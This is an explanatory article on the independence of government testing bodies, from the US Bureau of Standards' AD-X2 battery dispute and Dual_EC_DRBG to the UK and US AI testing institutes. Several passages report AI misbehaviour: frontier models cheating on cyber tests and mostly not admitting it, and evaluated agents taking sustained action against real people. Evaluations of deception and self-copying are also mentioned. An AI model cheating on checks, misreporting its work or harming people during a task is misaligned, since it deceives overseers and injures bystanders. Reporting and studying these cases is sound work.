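# Political independence of government technical testing bodies when their findings displease industry

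## What is a government testing body, and what would make it independent?

A government testing body is a public laboratory or office that measures how a product performs and reports the result, whether or not it can act on what it finds. Governments have long run such bodies for ordinary goods and instruments, and since 2023 for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Some findings cost companies money, and the officials responsible for them can lose their jobs. In 1953, the US administration dismissed the director of the National Bureau of Standards after the Bureau found a battery additive worthless. Political independence here means a testing body can choose its methods, reach its results and report them without interference from politicians or the companies whose products it tests.

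### Measuring, approving and ordering

Testing means determining one or more characteristics of an object by a specified procedure. This definition comes from the International Organization for Standardization, whose vocabulary *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) explains for American readers. Testing "does not include an attestation", which is a formal statement that the object meets a set of requirements. Certification is such a statement made by an organisation independent of both the maker and the user. Testing bodies are easy to confuse with certifiers, and also with regulators, which can give companies binding orders and can usually punish disobedience.

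The regulation of radio transmitters in the United States involves all these roles. The Federal Communications Commission, a regulator, requires transmitters to have a certificate. Private certifiers approved by the Commission issue the certificate and can use laboratories' test reports as evidence. A laboratory does not decide whether a transmitter goes on sale, but an honest certifier cannot issue the certificate if the laboratory's report shows a failure.

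So a company can lose its market because others act on the numbers of a body that only measures. Customers may also act on those numbers directly when they cannot check a claim for themselves. A motorist who pours an additive into a car battery cannot practically tell whether the battery would have lasted as long without it, but a laboratory can find out by comparing treated batteries with untreated ones. A government laboratory's findings also carry more weight than a competitor's because the laboratory has nothing to sell. In the federal regulations that CustomsMobile reproduces, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Bureau's successor, declares that its impartiality towards commercial products is in the national interest, and it refuses to approve, recommend or endorse any of them. That refusal stops companies from advertising a government endorsement and makes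 an adverse result harder to dismiss.

The boundaries are less clear in practice than the terms suggest. NIST says it does not certify information technology products, but it awards "validations" to products that accredited private laboratories have tested, and federal agencies use these validations when deciding what to buy. For a vendor that wants government customers, there may be little difference between validation and certification.

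### The Bureau and the AI institutes

Congress founded the National Bureau of Standards in 1901 because, according to NIST, American measurement lagged behind that of Britain and Germany and held industry back. By 1950 the bureau did far more than maintain the national units of measurement. NIST's *The National Bureau of Standards at Mid-Century* mentions work on radio propagation, the corrosion of buried gas pipelines and the calibration of clinical thermometers. Congress renamed the bureau NIST in 1988. It is part of the Department of Commerce, and *U.S. Standards System*, a guide on StandardsPortal.org, classes it as a non-regulatory agency.

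The US government's AI testing centre is part of NIST. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST calls it industry's "primary point of contact" within the government for testing, and assigns it to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate capabilities that may threaten national security (*Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*).

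Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025. It is part of a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and by its own account has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In its founding paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers wrote that it "is not a regulator" and would not declare any system "safe". The institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) likewise said that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers.

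### What testing a frontier model involves

An AI model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, so last year's frontier model may be unremarkable today. A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model before its developer releases it.

DSIT's founding paper set out four things for evaluators to examine. The first is how a model could help someone with bad intentions, for instance in cybercrime or in biological and chemical science. The second is harm to society, including biased outputs and manipulation. The third is the safeguards meant to prevent misuse, which evaluators test by attacking the whole system or by examining one safeguard at a time. The fourth is any ability that could let a system escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself.

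Much of this work consists of setting tasks and recording the results. In a cyber evaluation, testers may give the model software tools and let it act as an "agent", taking many steps to try to break into a computer system. Other studies measure "uplift", meaning how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model's help than without it. The best way to measure uplift is still unsettled, and NIST has put draft guidance on it out for public comment until 22 February 2027.

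Test results can embarrass developers. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five frontier models UK AISI tested for cheating on cyber tasks did cheat, and that most did not admit it when asked. The institute could not order anyone to act on the findings.

To test a model before release, the institute needs access from its developer. A laboratory can buy a battery additive in a shop, but an unreleased model exists only on its developer's computers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI has no legal power to compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill. This is voluntary access, which a developer may lawfully refuse or withdraw. Anyone can test open-weight models without asking, because their files are public, and CAISI did this in 2026 with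 GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. But open models lag behind closed ones. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and another recent open model performed on cyber tasks about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A tester limited to open models would therefore learn of new cyber abilities some months after they first appeared.

### Six points of control

Six decisions surround a testing body's measurement, and influence over any of them may be enough to change the body's answer. Someone who wants a different answer therefore rarely needs to falsify the measurement.

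- Leadership: who appoints, moves and dismisses the people in charge. In October 2026 the White House was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials there, according to a news report relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).
- Money: who sets the budget and for how long. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would put the US centre into law and authorise its funding.
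- What it tests: who draws up the list of products and risks. When a British minister renamed UK AISI, he told the UK Parliament that its work "doesn't centre on freedom of speech" or on deciding what counts as bias.
- Access: who decides whether the testers get the product. OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly keeping new models from UK AISI in September 2026, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.
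- Publication: who decides what the public reads, and when. DSIT's founding paper committed the institute to sharing its findings "appropriately", which leaves a good deal to discretion.
- What follows from a finding: who must respond, if anyone. The same paper gave UK AISI no responsibility for decisions to release a model.

Political scientists have a comparable checklist for regulators. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) scores an agency's legal independence on criteria such as how long its head serves, how the head can be removed, where the budget comes from, and whether the agency can make rules and impose sanctions. It has no indicators for publication or for access to what is being examined. That gap is probably small for regulators, since many of them can demand information by law, but it is large for an AI tester. An institute with a secure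 director and a generous budget would score well on several of the measures and could still have no unreleased model to test.

### Where the pressure comes from

A company can influence a testing body directly, without a politician's help. The plainest example is withholding a model, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in September 2026, whatever their reasons. A company can also offer jobs, threaten to sue or publicly attack the testers' competence.

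A company can also ask legislators or ministers to use powers it lacks, such as a minister's power to dismiss a public official. The maker of the battery additive appealed to politicians in this way before the 1953 dismissal.

Politicians with their own aims can also affect a testing body's independence. President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" on 29 September, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). He has called the new term more accurate, but *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found some agencies still using the old one. Changing a term doesn't alter a measurement, but changing a testing body's remit can. The British minister who renamed UK AISI said the change reflected priorities the institute had always had, yet its founding paper had listed biased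 outputs and systemic discrimination among its early subjects for evaluation. An elected government is entitled to redirect its own institute, and the minister said that other parts of his department handled bias, but the government still decided which findings the institute was likely to produce.

Gilardi and Maggetti measure independence from politicians and independence from industry separately, using indicators such as how often staff move between the agency and each group. They argue that an agency cannot serve both, so one with little independence from politicians should have a lot from industry. This seems too quick, because a company can work through a minister, and an agency that obeys the minister then obeys the company too. It can be very hard for outsiders to tell such a case from one in which the minister had the same idea as the company.

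### Capture, and independence on paper

A public body is captured when it comes to serve the industry it examines instead of the public. Gilardi and Maggetti trace the theory of capture to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that regulated industries have the incentive and the resources to shape their own regulation. Capture can happen without bribery, because officials who deal every day with the same firms, depend on them for information and may one day work for them can come to see problems as the firms do.

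Serving industry is often part of a testing body's job, which makes its independence harder to judge. In the statute that NIST reproduces, Congress wrote that the laboratory should serve industry, along with labour organisations and universities, by spreading knowledge of new technology. UK AISI's technical leaders include people who previously led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it would struggle to test frontier models without staff who understand how companies build them. Neither fact shows capture, and better evidence would be a pattern of avoiding certain tests or of softening or withholding unwelcome results.

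Legal protection is the usual remedy, but whether it works is disputed. Legal independence means the protections in a body's statute, such as a fixed term for its head or a rule that the head can be dismissed only for stated reasons. Independence in practice means how freely the body acts. Gilardi and Maggetti compare the two for 16 European regulators in their relations with elected politicians. Each extra point of legal independence was associated with an extra 0.37 of a point of independence in practice, with a standard error of 0.43, and legal differences accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in practice. Germany's financial regulator was more independent in practice than in law, while the opposite was true of Sweden's.

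Statutes may still matter, because with 16 cases and an error that size, the data are compatible with anything from no relation to a one-for-one relation between legal and actual independence. *Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012) measured actual independence differently, by whom governments appointed as chief executives of Western European agencies, and found legal independence to be an important determinant of it. The rule of law also mattered, as did the number of "veto players", the political actors whose consent a change of policy needs. The most likely reading is that legal protection helps, and helps most where other institutions make it hard to ignore. All of this evidence concerns regulators, many of which start with some legal separation from ministers, whereas UK AISI, as a directorate of a ministry, starts with very little.

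### The case for political control

A serious argument against making testing bodies too independent is that officials whom no elected person can direct or dismiss would spend public money and affect people's livelihoods without answering to anyone. When a government runs a testing body, it answers for that body, and voters can remove the government.

President Harry Truman acted on this view in 1947, when he vetoed a bill to create a national foundation to fund science. The bill followed a proposal by Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, to put the foundation under a board of outsiders who would choose its director. Truman later complained that the bill "eliminated the President from the Government of the United States". The version he signed in 1950 let the president appoint both the director and the board. Awarding grants involves choosing among public priorities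 and measuring a battery does not, so the argument applies less strongly to testing bodies, though it applies fully to their choice of what to test.

Independence does not guarantee competence. Gilardi and Maggetti cite Britain's Financial Services Authority, which was independent in law and in practice and had more than 2,500 staff. Critics blamed it for failing to prevent the financial crisis, and the government decided to break it up.

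Testers can also cause harm. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people. The testers had given the agents internet access to match what a real attacker would have. The institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened its controls with help from the national cyber security agency, and was able to resume most of its work by 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

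A testing body can also fail less visibly, by getting a result wrong. A false alarm loses a company sales it deserved, and a false reassurance leaves the public exposed to harm. DSIT's founding paper acknowledged that evaluators can underestimate what a system is able to do. Such errors need correcting, and for most products other scientists can do this by buying the product and repeating the test. Few outsiders can repeat a test on an unreleased AI model, so this check is weakest for AI, and the pressure to let a minister or the developer correct the result is correspondingly strong.

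## How did industry and other agencies press on the Bureau of Standards' radio and computing work?

Manufacturers, trade bodies and other federal agencies quarrelled with the National Bureau of Standards for decades before and after the dispute over the battery additive. In radio and computing, most of the quarrels were about money, patents or who should do the work, and very few were about whether a measurement was right.

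The main source for the years between the world wars, Cochrane's *Measures for Progress* (1966), is friendly to the Bureau, which commissioned it. Cochrane wrote of having had "a remarkable degree of freedom" in judging the Bureau's controversies. However, two Bureau directors read the complete text, and some of the best stories come from interviews with staff about thirty years after the events.

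### Radio measurements that broadcasters wanted

Americans owned perhaps 7,000 radio sets in 1921 and nearly 10 million in 1928, not counting home-made ones. In 1922 the Bureau issued instructions for building a crystal set for $10 and a vacuum-tube set for $23 to $37, and newspapers everywhere reprinted them, according to *The Tide of Commerce and Industry*, the chapter on the 1920s in NIST's history. The chapter mentions no objection from set makers to the Bureau teaching people to build their own, although the repair trades did complain loudly about a Bureau handbook on home maintenance.

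The Bureau's main radio measurements were of stations, not receivers. Hundreds of stations were competing for 89 channels, and a station that strayed from its assigned frequency could interfere with a distant one. When a listener in Baltimore complained of interference between a station in Cincinnati and one in California, the Bureau found that one of them was off its frequency by half a percent. From 1923 the Bureau broadcast signals of precisely known frequency so that stations could check their equipment, but it had no power to make them do so. The Commerce Department, which licensed stations, could not revoke a licence until Congress created the Federal Radio Commission in 1927. By then the industry was urgently asking for regulation.

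Companies also helped with a study of fading, the rise and fall in a received signal's strength. General Electric and Westinghouse provided the transmissions, and 23 university, industrial and commercial laboratories recorded the data. Good frequency measurements helped almost every broadcaster, which probably explains why nobody attacked them.

The damage came later, through the budget, although no one had challenged a radio measurement. In June 1934 the Bureau dismissed its whole applied radio group at College Park, Maryland, some 20 people, and closed the station. It kept its fundamental studies of how radio waves travel. NIST's *The Time of the Great Depression*, the next chapter of the history, treats this as a hint that the Bureau was abandoning work likely to produce patentable ideas that industry might otherwise find for itself. It is no more than a hint, because the director, Lyman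 Briggs, settled such cuts with his advisory committees by word of mouth, the stated reason was economy, and three of the group soon returned to work in Washington.

### The receiver that ran on house current

Early radio sets ran on storage batteries, which were a nuisance to recharge. In 1921 two members of the Bureau's radio section, Percival Lowell and Francis Dunmore, worked out how to run a set on household alternating current and suppress the hum it caused. They were working at the time on a radio relay project for the Army's air service, to which the invention was only remotely related.

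For 20 years the Bureau's staff had understood that the government would patent their inventions for public use. Lowell and Dunmore instead filed for patents in their own names, beginning in March 1922, and later licensed the Dubilier Condenser Corporation to make their device. The Bureau prompted the government to go to court, and in November 1922 its director, Samuel Stratton, made the understanding a written rule.

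The government lost at every level. In *United States v. Dubilier Condenser Corp* (1933), the Supreme Court said that an employee hired to invent must hand the patent to the employer, but one whose job does not include inventing keeps it, even after using the employer's time and materials. In the second case the employer gets only a "shop right", meaning free but non-exclusive use of the invention. The Court held that the government was entitled to no more than a private employer would be. The vote was six to three, according to Ballotpedia's *United States v. Dubilier Condenser Corp*.

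The inventors gained little from their victory. The Radio Corporation of America (RCA) had developed a tube in 1924 that did the same job. Dubilier sued RCA for infringement, but RCA won in 1937 on the ground that the Lowell and Dunmore patents were invalid.

The government started this dispute, which was over property rather than a test result. The case comes closest to the last of the six points of control, what follows from a finding, because it decided who could profit from the Bureau's work. It also exposed a risk to the Bureau's impartiality, since a scientist who holds a patent licensed to one manufacturer has a reason to favour that manufacturer when testing its rivals' products. There is no sign that Lowell or Dunmore did so. The government's advisers could not agree on a remedy. In December 1933 a business council advising the Commerce Department joined in recommending that the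 government own its employees' patents, and four days later recommended the opposite. President Truman settled the matter in 1950 with an order giving the government the rights to inventions that its employees made in their assigned work.

### Why the Bureau left out brand names

By the mid-1920s the Bureau was defending its rule against publishing test results on competing products by name. It argued that publishing them would "promote commercial injustice". A published ranking could ruin a company based on a few samples, and testing only some brands would hurt the ones the laboratory happened to choose. The Bureau also thought comprehensive testing of consumer goods was an impossibly large job, which it estimated would cost $100 million a year. Its total funds in its best-funded year, 1931, were a little over $4 million.

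The rule made unwelcome findings much less contentious, since a company had less to complain about when a report did not name it. In one case, Bureau tests indicated that tyres made with reclaimed rubber wore out so fast that reclaimed rubber at 7 cents a pound cost the motorist more than new rubber at 20 or even 40 cents. Manufacturers insisted through the 1930s that reclaimed rubber was good, and according to NIST's history they conceded the point only after the Second World War. But the dispute concerned a material that many companies used, and it seems to have gone no further than argument.

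Keeping peace with industry meant withholding useful test results from the public. Each year the Bureau tested hundreds of samples of dry batteries, the kind used in radios and flashlights, to guide the government's purchases, but households buying the same batteries could not learn from the Bureau which brands had lasted longest.

Stuart Chase and Frederick Schlink made this complaint famous in *Your Money's Worth* (1927). Schlink had been Stratton's technical assistant at the Bureau. The two men estimated that the Bureau, on about $2 million a year, saved the government more than $100 million by testing the goods the government bought. They argued that the same results would save the public at least $1 billion if the Bureau released them in a form shoppers could use. Chase and Schlink saw no justification for keeping the names secret, since taxpayers had paid for the tests.

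Their billion was a campaigner's figure, and it assumed that shoppers would read the results and act on them. The Bureau also replied, fairly, that it tested whether products suited government use, which was often not what a household needed to know. But this does not fully answer the complaint, because a government office and a family want much the same thing from a flashlight battery.

In 1933 a committee under the sociologist Robert Lynd concluded that the Bureau was too close to industry's point of view to be trusted with consumer standards. It proposed a separate government laboratory for consumers, but the administration turned the proposal down. Private organisations filled part of the gap, including Consumers' Research, which Schlink and Chase founded in 1929, and Consumers Union, which began publishing *Consumer Reports* in 1936. In 1952 the Bureau still needed a form letter to explain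 why it could not rate brands.

Control over the Bureau's findings here depended on publication, which the Bureau had given up in advance. Its one known attempt to compare makes of car suggests why it might have thought this prudent. At the request of other government agencies, it measured how automobile engines performed on the road, and Ford's new V-8 did markedly better than everything else on the market. The other manufacturers were displeased. The Bureau then lost 30 percent of its funds for engine research, abandoned the study and never published the results. NIST's history bases this account partly on a 1962 interview with William Meggers, whose own field was the analysis of light. It does not show that the manufacturers caused the cut, which came when the government was cutting almost everything. Still, this is the closest the interwar record comes to a suppressed finding, and it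 happened without anyone needing to dispute the measurement.

### Complaints of competition with private laboratories

Companies complained more often that the Bureau was doing their work. In 1922 a committee of electrical manufacturers told Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, that special appropriations from Congress were carrying the Bureau into fields never contemplated in its founding law. NIST's history suggests that the Bureau's recommendations on public utilities had annoyed the manufacturers. If so, their complaint about the scope of the Bureau's work was partly a complaint about its findings, though the two motives are hard to separate a century later.

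By 1929 the private laboratories were also objecting to the Bureau's work. Arthur D. Little, head of the research firm of the same name, wrote to the Bureau's director, George Burgess, that many prominent chemists thought it had gone "far outside its legitimate field" and were threatening to take the matter to the House committee that controlled its money. Burgess asked the Department of Justice for an opinion, and the department ruled that Congress had validly authorised the work.

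The Bureau won the legal argument but still lost research funding. In 1932, after complaints from the US Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers, the House set up a committee to investigate government competition with business. The committee's 253-page report did not name the Bureau, but it recommended limiting funds for government research for industry. In 1933 Congress cut the Bureau's appropriation for industrial research by 54 percent, which affected more than 100 projects. President Franklin Roosevelt was ordering cuts of 25 percent across the government at the time, so the Depression explains much of the reduction. That the Bureau's cut was deeper is some evidence that the complaints had worked.

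The choice of which projects to end also suggests industry influence. Two Bureau chemists, Burt Carroll and Donald Hubbard, had spent years learning how to make photographic emulsions, the light-sensitive coatings on film. Their emulsions were better than any on sale, and by publishing the method they threatened to make valuable trade secrets public. Their project was among the first to end. Carroll went to Eastman Kodak in 1934.

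The pressure on the Bureau's funding had extended to its choice of research. Its Visiting Committee, a panel of outside advisers, had questioned whether the emulsion work should continue, along with studies of ignition and flame in car engines. One member, Charles Kettering, ran research at General Motors. There is no evidence that he acted for his company, but a committee with such members was badly placed to judge whether industry could do without a given piece of government research.

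Other companies wanted the Bureau to do more. When the Commerce Department proposed in 1933 to hand most of the Bureau's work on commercial standards to a private body, the American Standards Association, many industries protested through their members of Congress, praising the Bureau's impartiality and superior facilities. Congress eventually took a similar view in the 1988 law that renamed the Bureau NIST, which put assistance to industry first among its functions. NIST's director, John Lyons, said at a 1991 symposium that no other federal laboratory with broad programmes had helping industry as a major assignment (NIST, 1992).

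### Computers for federal buyers

Companies had no reason to object to the Bureau's first large computing project. In 1938 it sponsored the Mathematical Tables Project, in which more than 400 people from New York's relief rolls, most with no mathematical background, calculated logarithms and other functions by hand. According to NIST's history, the Bureau's new research in those years did not encroach on industrial processes or threaten to disclose them.

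Electronic computers gave the Bureau of Standards the harder task of advising federal agencies on machines that nobody had yet built. In 1946 the Census Bureau wanted a computer, and J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, who had designed the wartime ENIAC, offered to make one. The Bureau of Standards asked George Stibitz, a computer designer formerly at Bell Laboratories, to assess the proposal. Stibitz thought too much of the design was unsettled to justify ordering a complete machine. The Bureau of Standards therefore paid for a design study and did not order the computer, UNIVAC, until 1948. While it waited, it built two computers of its own, one in Washington and one at a mathematics institute in Los Angeles that it later gave up.

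Such caution was hard on Eckert and Mauchly's small company, which was short of cash, and they sold it to Remington Rand in 1950. The caution was also reasonable, since UNIVAC was late and the Census Bureau did not accept it until 1951. The Bureau of Standards had judged a plan, so there was no test result to attack. But its judgment led so directly to a purchase contract that the last point of control, what follows from a finding, mattered most.

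The same point was at issue in the 1970s, when the Bureau took on IBM, a far stronger company that dominated the market for large computers. Smaller firms sold cheaper disk and tape drives that plugged into IBM's machines. The Brooks Act of 1965 had made the Commerce Department responsible for federal computer standards, and the Bureau did the technical work. In 1979 the department approved standards for connecting computers to storage equipment. They followed IBM's design, so that agencies could buy the parts from different suppliers.

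IBM opposed the connection standards, arguing that a fixed connection would hold back better designs. Any standard has that drawback, but one would also expect this argument from a dominant supplier that could make its rivals' products useless by changing the plug. Because IBM was contesting a purchasing rule, it did not need to show that the Bureau had measured anything wrongly.

### Dual_EC_DRBG and the National Security Agency

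The most serious case involved another government agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones. Encryption depends on random numbers that an eavesdropper cannot guess, and in 2006 NIST published a standard containing four methods of generating them. The NSA had designed one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG.

The method uses an elliptic curve, a set of points that can be added together and so multiplied by whole numbers. The standard fixed two points on the curve, P and Q. At each step the generator uses a secret number s to compute the point sQ, and releases most of that point's first coordinate as its random output. It then computes sP, whose first coordinate becomes the next secret number. Recovering s from the output is believed to be infeasible.

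Suppose, however, that whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. The output omits only 16 bits of the coordinate, so an eavesdropper who knows d can try the 65,536 possibilities and recover sQ. Multiplying by d gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, which reveals the next secret number. A little more output shows which possibility was right, and from then on the eavesdropper can predict everything the generator produces.

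Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, pointed this out at a cryptography conference in 2007. They did not claim that anyone knew d. John Kelsey of NIST had asked in 2004 where Q came from. A colleague working on the draft replied that the NSA had rejected generating it openly, and that he was not allowed to discuss this publicly. NIST published the method anyway, with an optional procedure for users who wanted to generate their own points.

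In September 2013 newspapers reported, from documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. NIST promptly advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG, and in 2014 it removed the method from its draft revision of the standard. Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA held d, the secret number relating the method's two points, but the agency's control over the points and its refusal to explain them make this the most likely explanation.

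NIST also asked a panel of outside experts, including the cryptographer Ronald Rivest, to review how it made such standards. The panel reported in July 2014 that NIST had relied too heavily on the NSA's expertise. The law required NIST to consult the NSA but not to follow its advice, and the panel recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers so that it could judge that advice and reject it if necessary. Because NIST had too few people able to challenge the NSA's advice, the NSA had influenced what NIST published without interfering with NIST's leadership or budget.

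## Why was the director of the Bureau of Standards dismissed over a battery additive?

Allen Astin lost his post as director of the National Bureau of Standards in March 1953 because the new Secretary of Commerce, Sinclair Weeks, believed the Bureau had wronged a small manufacturer, Jess Ritchie. Ritchie sold a powder called AD-X2 that he said would revive worn-out car batteries, and the Bureau's chemists had found it worthless. He accused the Bureau of getting a measurement wrong, which hardly anyone had done in the earlier quarrels over radio and computing, and some senators agreed with him.

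The dispute arose from the Bureau's tests for agencies that police fraud and false advertising. These tests cost less than $25,000 a year, under 0.05 percent of the whole programme, according to the National Bureau of Standards' *Report on Battery Additives* (1953).

### How a car battery goes bad

A lead-acid battery contains two sets of plates in dilute sulfuric acid. When the battery is fully charged, the paste on the positive plates is lead dioxide and the paste on the negative plates is spongy lead. As the battery delivers current, both pastes react with the acid and turn into lead sulfate:

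Pb + PbO₂ + 2H₂SO₄ → 2PbSO₄ + 2H₂O

Charging reverses the reaction. Discharge uses up acid, so a mechanic can estimate the state of charge from the liquid's specific gravity, its density relative to water.

New lead sulfate consists of very fine crystals that charging easily converts back. If the battery stays discharged for a long time, the crystals grow and the soft paste hardens into a mass that the acid can barely enter. Mechanics call such a battery "sulfated". It gives little current and is hard to charge. According to *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, the chapter on the affair in NIST's official history, alternating slow charging with discharging can still restore it, with nothing added except perhaps water.

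Sulfation was the most common battery problem of the period, partly because car generators charged unevenly (Martin, 2025). Dozens of sellers offered powders and liquids to cure it, which the trade called "battery dopes". The Bureau announced in 1925 that such solutions did not charge batteries. By 1931 it had heard of more than 100 of them, and it set out its findings in a four-page circular for people who wrote to ask.

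The Bureau of Standards' circular *Battery Compounds and Solutions* (1931) compared treated batteries with similar untreated ones. A discharged battery that was charged for half an hour delivered about half an hour's worth of current, with or without the product. Treatment made no essential difference to capacity, charging time or the amount of water a battery needed. Two of the most common ingredients were Epsom salts (magnesium sulfate) and Glauber's salts (sodium sulfate), and a solution containing 4 or 5 percent of either did not materially slow sulfation. The Bureau named no brands, as was its rule.

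### What AD-X2 contained

Ritchie was a bulldozer operator from Arkansas who had left school after the sixth grade and taught himself engineering by correspondence. After the war he bought into a small additive business in Oakland, California. He decided that its product was harmful and hired Merle Randall, an emeritus professor of chemistry at the University of California, to help him make a better one. Ritchie later testified that they ran more than 1,600 experiments and that the successful batch, which came out looking like melted glass, was an accident.

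Randall gave the powder a standing that no earlier battery dope had. He had co-written a standard textbook on chemical thermodynamics, and he staked his reputation on the product in letters to the Bureau. In April 1948 he wrote to George Vinal, who had led the Bureau's battery work for 30 years and had written a standard textbook of his own. Randall admitted he had been suspicious of the claims at first. He described the powder as a mixture of sodium sulfate and magnesium sulfate with nearly all the water driven out of the crystals, and said it acted quite differently from the ordinary salts.

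Vinal replied that this could not be true. Crystals of Epsom and Glauber's salts contain water molecules, which heating removes. But once the salts dissolve in battery acid, which is mostly water, the solution is the same whether or not the crystals were heated first.

That left the possibility of some other ingredient. The Bureau analysed five lots of AD-X2 and found 41 to 53 percent magnesium sulfate, 36 to 43 percent sodium sulfate, and water. The only other elements were impurities that also occur, in similar amounts, in commercial battery acid. Ritchie told the Senate in 1953 that trace elements were the key to the product. He mentioned silver but would not give a list, because he considered the formula a secret. Senator Hubert Humphrey, a trained pharmacist, pointed out that any skilled chemist could identify the elements.

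Ritchie's brochure promised that the powder would restore about 70 percent of discarded sulfated batteries to service. It also said the powder would revive a dead battery "providing there is no mechanical defect", which let the seller blame any failure on such a defect.

### Ritchie's campaign

Ritchie first complained that the Bureau had condemned AD-X2 without testing it, which was true in 1948. The Oakland Better Business Bureau, a local business association he belonged to, sent the Bureau samples and asked for a test, and so did Senator William Knowland of California. The Bureau refused both requests. It did not test commercial products for private parties, and its director, Edward Condon, told Knowland that AD-X2 did not differ significantly from materials it had already tried.

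Vinal tested the powder anyway in January 1949, on one new battery and one old one, and kept the result to himself. That June he wrote to the National Better Business Bureau, a New York organisation that had campaigned against battery dopes since the 1920s. He said the Bureau of Standards' policy was to wait until a government agency asked for a test, but did not mention that he had already done one. NIST interprets his silence as loyalty to the rule against publicising tests of branded goods, but that silence also let Ritchie go on advertising that the Bureau had never examined his product.

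Condon set the rule aside in August 1950, when he let the National Better Business Bureau answer Ritchie's advertising with a printed statement that named AD-X2 and said that such mixtures were "not beneficial". The group distributed 50,000 copies. The National Bureau of Standards later blamed Ritchie for this publicity, saying that he, 28 senators and the National Better Business Bureau had forced it to say whether it had tested the powder. The dates only partly support this. Ritchie's claims did prompt the statement, but most of the senators wrote in the second half of 1951, a year after Condon gave his permission.

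This helped Ritchie at first. *Newsweek* published a favourable article about a small businessman at odds with a government laboratory, and his sales rose sharply. In January 1951 the Bureau published its full findings as Circular 504, again without naming brands, and publicised them with a press release and two articles. Ritchie's sales fell from $75,000 in the first quarter of 1951 to $40,000 in the last.

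Battery manufacturers also had a stake in the result. Ritchie's dealers reconditioned old batteries and sold them cheaply with a one-year guarantee, which alarmed the manufacturers. Their trade association lobbied the Federal Trade Commission to act against him, and manufacturers pressured trade magazines to refuse his advertisements. Most of the industry therefore sided with the Bureau. Blake O'Connor, who worked for the Senate's small business committee, took the manufacturers' hostility as evidence that AD-X2 worked. It was weak evidence, because cheap reconditioned batteries would have hurt the manufacturers whether AD-X2 or the charging had revived the batteries.

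In August 1951 Ritchie asked his distributors to write to Congress. Between July and December, 28 senators and one congressman sent the Bureau a total of 40 letters. Ritchie told the Senate that a distributor would write to a senator, the senator would write to the Bureau, and the Bureau's answer would be passed back through them to Ritchie, who could then see how its scientists were thinking.

Bureau officials noticed that the complaints changed as they answered them. The first letters complained that the Bureau had refused to test AD-X2. Later ones complained that it had run only laboratory tests, which they called meaningless. Still later letters said that laboratory tests were significant but that the Bureau's were not. By the autumn of 1951 Condon had resigned and Astin, a physicist who had worked at the Bureau since 1930, was acting director.

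### The Bureau's tests

The early evidence on AD-X2 itself was thin. For Circular 504, Vinal's section followed five badly sulfated batteries for six months, leaving one cell in each untreated for comparison. Only one battery received AD-X2. Another received a different commercial additive, and the other three received mixtures made by the laboratory. The treated cells did no better than the untreated ones. The circular had stronger evidence from an Army trial of 200 batteries in vehicles, which compared treated and untreated cells and also found no benefit.

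The Bureau did much more testing after Ritchie complained to Congress and two agencies investigated. The Federal Trade Commission and the Post Office Department, which policed mail fraud, each asked for new tests. The Bureau used six discarded and six new batteries for the Post Office, and six discarded ones for the Commission. To answer the objection that it had not used the maker's method, it followed a procedure Randall had devised in both sets of tests. From March 1952 to May 1953, the Bureau tested the powder in 102 old batteries and 24 new ones and found no benefit.

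Astin hoped to end the dispute with one test whose terms Ritchie had accepted in advance. Ritchie proposed what he called a "suicide test", a long overcharge followed by discharges at up to 300 amperes. To his credit, he boldly predicted that the paste in the treated batteries would come out soft, porous and firmly attached, while the untreated positive plates would fall apart when twisted between finger and thumb.

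Ritchie's plan had weaknesses as an experiment. He wanted odd-numbered batteries treated and even-numbered ones left alone, with each group on its own charging circuit. Anyone handling the batteries would have known which were which, and any difference between the two circuits would have looked like an effect of the powder. Astin answered on 23 May 1952 with stricter terms, which the National Bureau of Standards reprinted in the appendices to its report:

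- The Bureau would supply 21 shelf-sulfated batteries and divide each into two, giving 42 six-volt units. Ritchie would inspect and repair them until he was satisfied that they were mechanically sound.
- The Bureau would treat half the cells, choosing them at random by a method that its statisticians devised, and put equal numbers of treated and untreated cells on each circuit.
- Only Astin would hold the key to which cells contained AD-X2.
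- Because old batteries vary, the statisticians would decide how large a difference in capacity had to be before it counted as more than chance.

Ritchie accepted most of this three days later, but he asked that 20 of the six-volt units follow his own layout, with ten wholly treated and ten wholly untreated, and that the other 20 follow Astin's. He also wanted an observer present.

Bureau staff charged the batteries from 3 to 7 June, recording the voltage, temperature and specific gravity of every cell. They then discharged the batteries to measure capacity. Finally, they opened five treated and five untreated batteries, and nine people, including Ritchie, rated the plates without knowing which had been treated. The statisticians converted the ratings into scores and ranks and compared the two groups.

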